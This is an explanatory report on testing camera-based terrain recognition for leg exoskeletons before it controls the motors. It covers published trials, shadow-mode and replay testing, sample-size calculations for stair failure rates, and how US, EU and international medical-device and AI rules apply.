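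*Leveraging Geometric Modeling-Based Computer Vision for Context Aware Control* (Tricomi, Piccolo and colleagues, 2025) supports the energy result, using the geometric stair detection mentioned earlier instead of the trained classifier. With six participants, camera-based assistance saved 18.9% of the energy going upstairs, compared with 5.2% for assistance without the camera. Going downstairs, the savings were 10.1% and 4.7%. A similar benefit from two different vision methods makes it less likely that the first result was due to chance, but both studies had too few participants to measure the risk of falling.

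Participants' expectations can also affect results like these. *From Vision to Assistance* (2026) tested a back-support exoskeleton with a camera on 15 healthy volunteers, who bent down and lifted without the device, with it, and with the camera also active. The researchers did not tell them when the camera was controlling the assistance, so that knowing could not influence their ratings of comfort and trust. In the study of brain and muscle signals, by contrast, participants knew which control method they were using. They also tried the methods in a fixed order, so practice and tiredness may have affected the comparison.

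### What ReWalk published about its prototype

There is much less public evidence on rigid medical exoskeletons. In November 2023, ReWalk Robotics announced a "successful demonstration" of a proof-of-concept terrain-sensing prototype that it said could make decisions autonomously. An Israeli government programme funded the work through a consortium of nine companies and several universities, which began a three-year term in May 2022.

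The announcement doesn't identify the sensors or the types of terrain, state how many people wore the prototype, or give an accuracy or error rate. It also doesn't explain what the exoskeleton did when it made an error, or whether the wearer could refuse a mode change.

A demonstration shows that a system can work, but not how often it fails. At 95% confidence, the true failure rate could be as high as 95% after one successful attempt, and still as high as 26% after ten in a row.

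### When to connect the software to the motors

The argument for connecting the software to the device early is that open-loop tests miss problems that appear only when a person wears the device. Accuracy alone also doesn't reliably show how harmful errors will be. If Tricomi's team had waited until the classifier was reliable at transitions, it might not have learned that the errors caused no falls in its exosuit, or that the camera saved so much effort. Early trials can also stop a team from spending years on improvements that make little difference to the wearer.

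Developers have the most reason to wait before letting the software control the device when users cannot catch themselves if they stumble. A short trial can easily miss a dangerous error that occurs once in a thousand staircases, and its success may encourage developers to remove safeguards too soon. Wu and Stirling found that early errors can also have lasting effects on how people walk. They advise letting people get used to an exoskeleton in a predictable setting, such as a treadmill, before using it on ramps or uneven ground.

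The device determines which argument should prevail. Early closed-loop tests seem reasonable for an exosuit worn by healthy volunteers, because a wrong label changes only how much the suit helps. For a rigid exoskeleton, developers can install the camera and software early but keep them from controlling the motors until both have passed other tests.

### Replay, simulation and tests without control of the motors

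Developers can first record video on the exoskeleton while the wearer selects the modes by hand, then test each new version of the software on the recordings. The video reflects the camera's real height, tilt and motion, and these tests put nobody at risk. Developers can also add faults to the recordings, such as a frozen picture or a half-second delay. They need to hold some recordings back for a final test, because if they keep adjusting the software to do well on the same recordings, its score will overstate how well it handles new video.

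The 2026 study of stroke patients used recordings in a similar way to test software that estimates the stage of each step. Patients wore a powered knee exoskeleton that gave no assistance, followed a preset path or adapted its help to their needs. The researchers ran the new software on the recordings afterwards, so it never influenced the device. The three types of control produced a wider range of walking patterns than a single type would have. However, the patients walked on a straight, level, seven-metre walkway without canes or walkers, which is much easier than moving around a home.

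Simulation allows developers to test errors that would be too dangerous to try on a person. Using a computer model of the body and the exoskeleton, they can simulate missing the top of a staircase thousands of times, at different speeds and stages of the step, which can reveal which errors are critical and which stopping method works best. The results depend on how well the model represents the wearer's reactions. A model of a healthy person would make many falls look avoidable when they are not. Simulated images also tend to be cleaner than real ones.

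The next step, which engineers often call shadow mode, is to run the software live on a worn exoskeleton without letting it control the motors. The software records which locomotion mode it would have chosen and when, while the wearer keeps selecting modes with the buttons. Each button press shows which mode the wearer wanted. If someone walks past a staircase without climbing it, the label "stairs" is correct, but an automatic change of mode would have been wrong.

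In shadow mode, the vision software labels the terrain but does not control the device. Developers can use it to measure false alarms, missed stairs and warning distance in ordinary life. But a wearer who selects modes by hand stops in front of the stairs, which gives the camera a long, steady view. An automatic system would have to decide while the wearer was still moving, so developers should count only the labels that arrive before the wearer slows down. Shadow mode also cannot show how people would react to an automatic step.

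For the first closed-loop tests, a harness attached to an overhead rail can catch a falling wearer. Researchers can then introduce errors on purpose, as the prosthesis team did in its 2012 pilot. A force sensor on the harness can count near-falls by recording each time the harness supports part of the wearer's weight. The harness may also steady the wearer or make them less cautious, so the count could be too low. Most harness systems cover only a short route, often with a single staircase, so they test the exoskeleton's movements better than they test the classifier.

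After that, developers can give the software control in stages. At first it might only slow the exoskeleton down, then propose mode changes for the wearer to confirm, and only later change modes by itself.

### How many staircases a test needs

Suppose a manufacturer wants to claim that its software fails at fewer than 1 in 10,000 stair approaches. A failure here means that the software does not recognise the stairs in time for a safe change of mode. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent approaches without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 5%:

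(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which means *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*

With *p* = 1/10,000, the test needs about 30,000 approaches without a failure. At 20 approaches a day, one wearer would take 1,500 days, or just over four years. If failures occur, the test has to be longer.

| Failures in the test | Approaches needed | Days for one wearer | Days for 100 wearers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 1,500 | 15 |
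| 1 | 47,400 | 2,370 | 24 |
| 2 | 63,000 | 3,150 | 32 |

Before starting the test, developers must choose its length and the number of failures they will allow. If they extend the test after each failure until the result is good enough, the confidence is no longer 95%.

The software also has to fail much less often than claimed to have a good chance of passing. If its true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, it has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 approaches without a failure. At 1 in 100,000, the chance is about 74%.

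Published experiments can reveal a bad system, but they are far too small to establish that a system is safe. In *Level-Ground and Stair Adaptation for Hip Exoskeletons*, seven healthy people aged 21 to 32 each completed 20 trials with a chest-mounted depth camera, and each of the 140 trials included one approach to upward stairs. Even if the software had recognised the stairs every time, its true failure rate could still have been about 2%.

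The calculation also assumes that the approaches are independent, which is rarely true. Someone who climbs the same staircase at home 20 times a day mostly tests that one staircase. If each wearer contributes *m* approaches, the number that count as independent is roughly

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

where *r* measures how similar one wearer's results are to each other, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose 50 wearers each complete 600 approaches and *r* is only 0.01. The 30,000 approaches then count as about 4,300, enough to claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,400. More wearers and more buildings would therefore improve the test more than extra weeks with the same people.

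Twenty approaches a day may also be too optimistic for people who use an exoskeleton at home. The paralysed veterans in the American trial walked very little in theirs. A manufacturer could collect many more approaches from healthy people wearing only the camera, but those pictures would not reflect how a real user leans and moves. Each major change to the software would require new evidence, although replaying earlier recordings could reduce how much is needed.

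Even if the software failed only once in 10,000 approaches, a wearer who approached 20 staircases a day would experience a failure about every 500 days. Among 1,000 such wearers, there would be an average of two failures a day, and the checks, the wearer or a companion would have to prevent each one from causing a fall.

### Possible pass criteria

*Safety in Wearable Robotic Exoskeletons* (Nasr, Inkol and McPhee, 2025) provides guidelines that can help developers decide what to test. It lists hazards including sensor failure, faulty control software, problems with machine-learning models, lost communication, unexpected interactions with the wearer, and falls. It suggests design, control and testing measures for each hazard. It also covers checks before use, user training, emergency response and monitoring during use.

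Developers still have to turn such a list into tests that a device can pass or fail. The thresholds below are suggestions based on the evidence and examples above, and no authority has adopted them.

| What to test | Possible pass mark | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on stored images | No video, wearer or building appears in both training and test sets, and each transition has its own result | The retest by Kurbis and colleagues and the low transition scores of Tricomi and colleagues |
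| Speed | 99% of labels arrive within 0.2 seconds of the picture, on the hardware the wearer will use | Five frames per second, and the delay in the smart glasses |
| Warning distance | The software recognises stairs at least 90 centimetres ahead at 0.4 metres per second | The time a surprised wearer needs, plus the wait for a safe point in the step |
| Missed stairs | None in 30,000 approaches in shadow mode, spread over many wearers and buildings | The sample-size calculation |
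| Wrong assistance from a light device | Fewer than 5% of strides | The lower end of the limit that Wu and Stirling recommend |
| Camera faults | The exoskeleton reaches a safe state every time the camera is blocked, frozen or unplugged | The sensor and communication failures that Nasr and colleagues list |

The 5% limit would be much too high for a rigid exoskeleton. If the device chose the wrong mode at 5% of staircases, a wearer who approached 20 a day would average one error a day.

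At startup, the wearer could point the camera at a printed pattern a known distance away. If the software could not find the pattern or measured the wrong distance, automatic mode selection would stay off, because the lens might be dirty or the mount might have slipped. During use, the exoskeleton could track how often the wearer rejects the modes it proposes and return to manual selection if rejections become more frequent.

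Developers should also repeat the closed-loop tests with the people who will use the device, because settings that suit healthy people can be unsafe for others. *A Mode-Unified, Continuous, and Biomimetic Control Strategy* (2026) describes a powered artificial leg that ten people with above-knee amputations used on level ground, ramps and stairs. When the leg copied how able-bodied people place the heel while walking downhill or downstairs, the knee bent too far and made the users unstable. The researchers corrected this by changing the joint angles at heel contact by up to 10°.

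## What regulators and standards require

The main American, European and international rules for leg exoskeletons require manufacturers to show that the whole device is safe for its stated use. None appears to set an error rate for terrain recognition, and none requires developers to test vision software before connecting it to the motors. The table lists the requirement closest to a vision test in each set of rules.

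| Rule or standard | Products covered | Closest requirement to a vision test |
|---|---|---|
| US exoskeleton rule (21 CFR 890.3480) | Medical leg exoskeletons | Tests of the accuracy of device features, and clinical tests on representative terrain |
| FDA guidance on AI software (not binding) | Medical devices with AI | Performance tests on data kept separate from the training data |
| ISO 13482 | Personal care robots that are not medical devices | Wrong autonomous decisions must not create an unacceptable risk |
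| IEC 80601-2-78 | Medical rehabilitation robots | The device must stay safe after any single fault |
| ISO 14971 | All medical devices | The manufacturer estimates each risk and sets its own limit |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Medical devices | Software must be reliable and perform as intended |
| EU AI Act | High-risk AI systems | Accuracy must be appropriate, and the instructions must state it |
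| Consumer product law | Exoskeletons for hiking or leisure | Products must be safe in normal use |

### The American rule for powered exoskeletons

US law sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. A new kind of device starts in class III, where the manufacturer normally needs full approval before selling it. In June 2013 Argo Medical Technologies (now Lifeward) asked the FDA to put its ReWalk exoskeleton in class II instead. The agency agreed a year later and wrote a rule for all devices of this kind, published in full in the Federal Register (2015).

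The rule covers prescription motorised braces used for medical purposes on "paralyzed or weakened limbs". A company that wants to sell one must submit a premarket notification, known as a 510(k), showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market and meets the rule's special controls, which are requirements written for this type of device.

The order lists nine health risks and the measures that address each. Three of these risks are closely related to the choice of locomotion mode.

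| Risk | Measures |
|---|---|
| Instability, falls and related injuries | Twelve, including clinical testing, training, software validation, durability testing and labelling |
| Malfunction that stops the device or moves it unexpectedly | Eleven, most of them the same |
| Use error | Clinical testing, training and labelling |

Automatic mode selection would move some errors from the last row to the first two. If a wearer selects stair mode on a flat floor today, the manufacturer can treat it as use error and respond with better training and clearer warnings. If a classifier makes the same choice, the wearer is not at fault, and the manufacturer has to address the error through its software and tests.

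The special controls require software verification, validation and hazard analysis. Verification checks that the software meets its specification, and validation checks that it does what the user needs. A classifier could pass verification by reaching the 97% accuracy its developers specified, then fail validation because most of its errors happen at the foot of a staircase.

Bench tests must show that the device's commands and safeguards work under worst-case conditions, including after durability testing. They must also cover sensor performance and "the accuracy of device features and safeguards". A terrain camera would presumably count as such a feature, so the manufacturer would have to measure its accuracy, but the rule sets no minimum accuracy.

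The manufacturer must also test manual override controls "if present", so the rule does not explicitly require an override. This leaves a gap for camera-guided devices, though it matters little when the wearer chooses every mode by hand. FDA reviewers could still refuse a design that gave the wearer no way to intervene.

Clinical tests must account for how much supervision the wearer needs and where the device will be used, including the obstacles and terrain typical of those places. A company that wanted to use a camera to switch the device into stair mode at home would need to test it on stairs like those in people's homes. The rule does not mention camera problems such as poor lighting, misleading floor patterns or a blocked lens.

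The clinician, the wearer and the companion must be trained to recognise safe environments and use every safety feature. The labelling must explain all the modes and controls and summarise the clinical tests, including adverse events and the obstacles and terrain used. The codified text in FindLaw's *Powered lower extremity exoskeleton*, last updated in January 2025, still requires this summary, so a clinician can find out whether a device's trials included stairs.

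Separate rules cover experiments on people. Before testing a device that poses a significant risk, American researchers need approval from both an ethics committee and the FDA, and they must report earlier laboratory tests in the application. A reviewer could then ask for image-recognition results. This is the closest American law comes to requiring vision tests before a closed-loop trial, but the reviewer decides whether to ask for them, and the law sets no minimum.

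### How permitted use limits the risk

A manufacturer can avoid some hazards by limiting where people may use its device. Eve and ReWalk fall under the same rule, but their permitted uses are very different.

| | Eve | ReWalk (US) |
|---|---|---|
| Wearers | Adults with a spinal cord injury at any level | Adults with an injury between T7 and L5 at home, or T4 and T6 in rehabilitation institutions |
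| Places | Level indoor floors and adjoining patios, balconies and terraces | Indoors and outdoors, on level surfaces and mild slopes |
| Stairs and kerbs | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Second person | Trained companion within arm's reach | Certified companion at home, therapist in rehabilitation |
| Choice of movement | Hand controller | Wrist unit, crutch buttons and body movements |

T4 is a vertebra in the upper back, and L5 is one in the lower back. A person with a higher injury usually has less trunk control, which makes balancing on crutches harder. Eve balances itself, so Wandercraft can offer it to people without trunk control.

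The surface must be smooth as well as level. Wandercraft permits hard flooring, low-pile carpet and outdoor concrete, but rules out even the short ramps between pavement and road. American accessibility standards generally limit such ramps to a slope of 1 in 12, or just under 5 degrees. Wandercraft (2026) describes training in level walking, tight spaces and daily activities.

Under these limits, Eve doesn't need a stair mode, but the wearer and the companion still have to keep it away from the edge of any staircase leading down from the hall. Using a camera only to stop the device near an edge could help. It would be easier to justify than using one to select climbing movements, because a false alarm on a level floor would usually cause only an unnecessary stop, provided the exoskeleton stopped with both feet down.

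### The evidence behind ReWalk's stair mode

The ReWalk exoskeleton needed FDA clearance for use on stairs, which it received in March 2023. It was physically identical to the version already on sale, and its manufacturer had only enabled a previously disabled mode, so earlier tests of the electronics and software still applied. The company added a mechanical loading test for stairs and had certified users try stairs, kerbs and outdoor walking in a variety of environments.

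It also studied how well 11 wearers and 11 companions could operate the controls. After a short, partial training session, they completed 99% of the tasks without visible difficulty, and nobody was hurt.

Most of the real-world evidence came from the European survey of 47 people who used the stair mode. They had climbed or descended an average of 383 stairs each over an average of 26 months. By the company's own figure of 17 stairs to a floor, that is less than one floor a month. The whole group covered about 1,060 floors:

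18,038 / 17 ≈ 1,061

Even if all of those had gone without a failure and counted as independent trials, they would only support a claim that the failure rate is at most about 1 in 350. Supporting the earlier target of 1 in 10,000 would take nearly 30 times as many.

The survey evidence was reasonable for a function that the wearer selects while standing still. It covers people who looked at a staircase, decided to climb it and pressed a button, so it is not evidence of how a camera would make that decision.

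A later clearance, for the ReWalk 7 in March 2025, required even less. *K241822*, Innolitics' summary of the clearance, lists no clinical data. The manufacturer relied on bench tests and recognised standards, although the new model added crutch buttons and a smartwatch. With the new buttons, the wearer still makes the choice, so the clearance would be a weak precedent for software that chooses for the wearer.

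### What a learned classifier would change

The 510(k) route requires a new device to be equivalent to an older one. The new device may use different technology, but the difference must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. ReWalk argued in its application that stair use raised no such questions.

That argument would be harder to make for an exoskeleton guided by a camera. The FDA does not appear to have cleared an exoskeleton that chooses its own locomotion mode from images, so the manufacturer would have to compare its device with one whose wearer selects the mode by pressing a button. If the agency decided that automatic selection raised different questions, the manufacturer would need a new classification, as Argo did in 2013, or full approval.

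Two FDA guidance documents cover AI software in medical devices. Guidance sets out the agency's thinking and is not legally binding, but companies generally follow it because FDA staff use it when reviewing applications.

One guidance document, still a draft when published in January 2025, covers the whole life of an AI-enabled device. It recommends what to include in a marketing application and how to design, develop, deploy and maintain the software (Morrison Foerster, 2025). It also recommends testing on data that are independent of the training data and reporting results for relevant groups of patients. The leaked frames in StairNet's first test would conflict with the recommendation to use independent test data.

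The FDA has been slow to issue the final version, which it put on its second-tier "B-list" for fiscal 2026. On 1 October 2026 the agency moved it to its top priorities for the next 12 months, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). The public can comment on the priorities until 30 November.

Regulators are also likely to consider who is in the training data. MedTech Dive reports that Michelle Tarver, who directs the FDA's device centre, told a conference that AI training data must reflect the intended users. A manufacturer that trained its classifier mainly on ExoNet, which one healthy man recorded, would need strong evidence from people who use crutches or walk in the device.

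The other document, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), is final and concerns changes after clearance. The FDA published it in December 2024 and issued the current version on 18 August 2025, as the National Law Review reports. It lets a company describe future changes to its AI software in advance. If the agency authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application for each one, as the law firm Ballard Spahr explains.

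A plan has three parts:

- a description of the changes the company intends to make
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing the update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the company will control those risks

Without a predetermined change control plan, a company has to submit a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, and for any major change to its intended use. A retrained terrain classifier could easily meet the first condition, because it may change which movement the exoskeleton makes at a staircase. The table applies these rules to four hypothetical updates.

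| Update | With an authorised plan | Without a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on more tiled floors, with the same camera and labels | No new submission if the plan covers it and the model passes the agreed tests | New submission if safety could change significantly |
| A camera with a wider view | New submission unless the plan covers it | Probably a new submission |
| A new label that triggers stair descent | Probably a new submission | Probably a new submission |
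| Stair use on a device cleared only for level floors | New submission | New submission |

The later StairNet model was more accurate overall than the first but slightly worse at recognising the approach to a staircase. That update would have passed a protocol that set a pass mark only for overall accuracy. A safer protocol would set a separate limit for each transition and require the company to withdraw an update that failed any of them.

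FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) records that the agency received the application for Eve on 5 February 2026 and decided on it on 3 August. The agency did not authorise a predetermined change control plan. If Wandercraft wanted to add a camera that chose Eve's movements, it would almost certainly have to apply again, which would take about six months at the pace of the first application.

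### Standards for stops, faults and loss of balance

Regulators often accept compliance with a technical standard as evidence that a device meets some legal requirements. Two international standards cover wearable robots, and the product's purpose determines which one applies.

ISO 13482, published in 2014, covers personal care robots, including those strapped to the body, but excludes medical devices. By 2025 the International Organization for Standardization was preparing a new edition for service robots in general. The 2014 edition addresses loss of balance, stops and incorrect autonomous decisions. According to the standard, a designer can make a decision more reliable or limit the harm a wrong one can do. A hip exosuit limits the harm, for example, if the label its classifier assigns changes only the strength of its assistance.

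Machine-safety standards distinguish three kinds of stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power at once. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop also brings it to rest under control but leaves the power on. Cutting the power is safe for most factory robots, but in an exoskeleton it can make a paralysed wearer collapse. The designer therefore has to show that the wearer stays supported after the stop.

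For control systems, ISO 13482 uses performance levels, which limit how often a safety function may fail dangerously. At level d, a common requirement for robots, the limit is one dangerous failure in a million hours. Suppose that a wearer approaches ten staircases an hour and the classifier misses 1 in 10,000:

10 × 1/10,000 = 1/1,000 missed staircases per hour

That is a thousand times the level d limit, but the comparison has no legal force. Performance levels are based on failures of the control system, such as a broken sensor or a short circuit, and a classifier that labels a staircase as level ground may be running as designed on working hardware.

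The same difficulty arises with IEC 80601-2-78, the standard for medical robots used in rehabilitation, which the International Electrotechnical Commission published in 2019 and amended in 2024. It builds on the general standard for medical electrical equipment, which requires devices to stay safe in normal use and after any single fault. A test laboratory can unplug the camera or cut a wire and check that the exoskeleton reaches a safe state. A misleading floor pattern doesn't count as this kind of fault, so an exoskeleton could pass every such test and still try to climb a step that isn't there.

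ISO 14971 is better suited to errors of this kind because it covers every hazard, including those that arise when nothing has broken. The current edition dates from 2019. The manufacturer identifies each hazard, estimates the risk, reduces it and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It then has to keep checking those estimates against reports from actual use. Manufacturers often divide the probability of harm into two parts:

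probability of harm = *P*₁ × *P*₂

Here *P*₁ is the probability of a hazardous situation, such as walking into an undetected staircase, and *P*₂ is the probability that the situation leads to injury. If the classifier misses 1 staircase in 10,000 and 1 miss in 20 causes a serious injury, the probability of serious injury is 1 in 200,000 each time the user approaches a staircase.

The number of injuries then depends on how often people use stairs. If 1,000 wearers each approached ten staircases a year, close to the rate in the ReWalk survey, there would be about one serious injury every 20 years. If automatic selection led them to approach 20 a day, there would be about 37 a year. A risk estimate based on present habits could therefore be far too low for a device that makes stairs easier to use.

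ISO 14971 sets an order of preference for reducing risk, with safer design first, then protective measures, then warnings and training. A manufacturer that relied on the instruction "always watch the floor" would be using the weakest of these. The standard does not set an acceptable number of injuries. In 2023, the British and American standards bodies published BS/AAMI 34971, a guide to applying ISO 14971 to machine learning.

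A related software standard, IEC 62304, which both ReWalk clearances cite, is stricter in one respect. When a manufacturer decides how rigorously to develop a piece of software, it has to assume that the software will fail and consider what would happen next. For terrain recognition, the manufacturer must assume that the classifier will miss a staircase and consider whether anything outside the software, such as a companion or a mechanical brake, would prevent an injury.

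### European duties

In the European Union, a medical exoskeleton falls under the Medical Device Regulation. Its software must be reliable and perform as the manufacturer intends, and the manufacturer must reduce the risks from a single fault as far as possible. The regulation also requires a clinical evaluation. For all but the lowest-risk devices, an independent organisation called a notified body checks the evidence and must approve later changes that could affect safety.

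Permitted uses in Europe can differ from those in the United States. Lifeward lists ReWalk's European purpose as routine walking "in an urban terrain", including stairs, for people with lower limb disabilities, and does not specify levels of spinal injury. European wearers had the stair function from 2015, about eight years before Americans did.

The AI Act would treat the software as high-risk AI and add duties if two conditions hold. The AI must be a medical device or a safety component of one, and the device must require a check by a notified body. A classifier that chooses a rigid exoskeleton's movements would probably meet the first condition. Whether it meets the second depends on the device's risk class.

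Developers of high-risk AI have to design it so that people can oversee it. These overseers must be able to understand its limits, reject its output and stop it in a safe state. They should also be aware that people tend to trust machines too much. For an exoskeleton, the overseers would be the wearer and the companion. A stop button that worked only after the foot had hit the stair riser would meet this duty poorly, even if it stopped the motors immediately.

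The Act also requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness against errors and faults. The manufacturer must state the accuracy in the instructions, but the Act sets no minimum for any task. A company might state 98% accuracy for all images and leave out the lower figure for transitions. Notified bodies could prevent this by asking for results on each kind of terrain and each transition.

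These duties do not apply yet. The 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments that came into force on 27 July, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for some systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The details may still change, because in December 2025 the European Commission proposed applying the Act's requirements to medical devices mainly through the medical device rules.

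Even then, the Act will not apply to most early development, because it exempts research and testing before a product goes on sale, apart from tests in real-world conditions. A laboratory could connect an untested classifier to an exoskeleton without breaking the Act, although it would still need ethical approval before anyone wore the device.

### Consumer exoskeletons

The American exoskeleton rule applies only to devices for medical purposes. A similar machine sold for hiking, without medical claims, generally falls outside the rule and needs no 510(k), clinical trial, prescription or certified companion. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can act against a dangerous product, but usually only after people have bought it.

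Vastnaut's *Engineering towards Synergy* (2026) shows what companies can promise in this market. The American start-up announced an exoskeleton with four motors, at the hips and knees, whose AI "adapts instantly" on climbs, descents and unpredictable terrain. The announcement included no error rate or test results and did not identify the sensors that detect the terrain. Prototype trials were only about to begin.

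European law requires more of manufacturers before sale. They must assess the risks of a powered machine and keep technical documentation. A new Machinery Regulation will replace the present directive on 20 January 2027. It requires an outside check of certain machine-learning components that perform a safety function and change their own behaviour. A terrain classifier that only adjusts the assistance and does not change after sale would probably not need that check. Manufacturers can also follow ISO 13482 voluntarily.

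Which rules apply to an exoskeleton depends on what the manufacturer says it is for, but buyers may use it for something else. Less strict rules make sense for a light device worn by a healthy hiker, but an older person with weak legs can also order a hiking exoskeleton with a terrain camera and wear it on the stairs at home, without a clinician's assessment or anyone trained to catch them.
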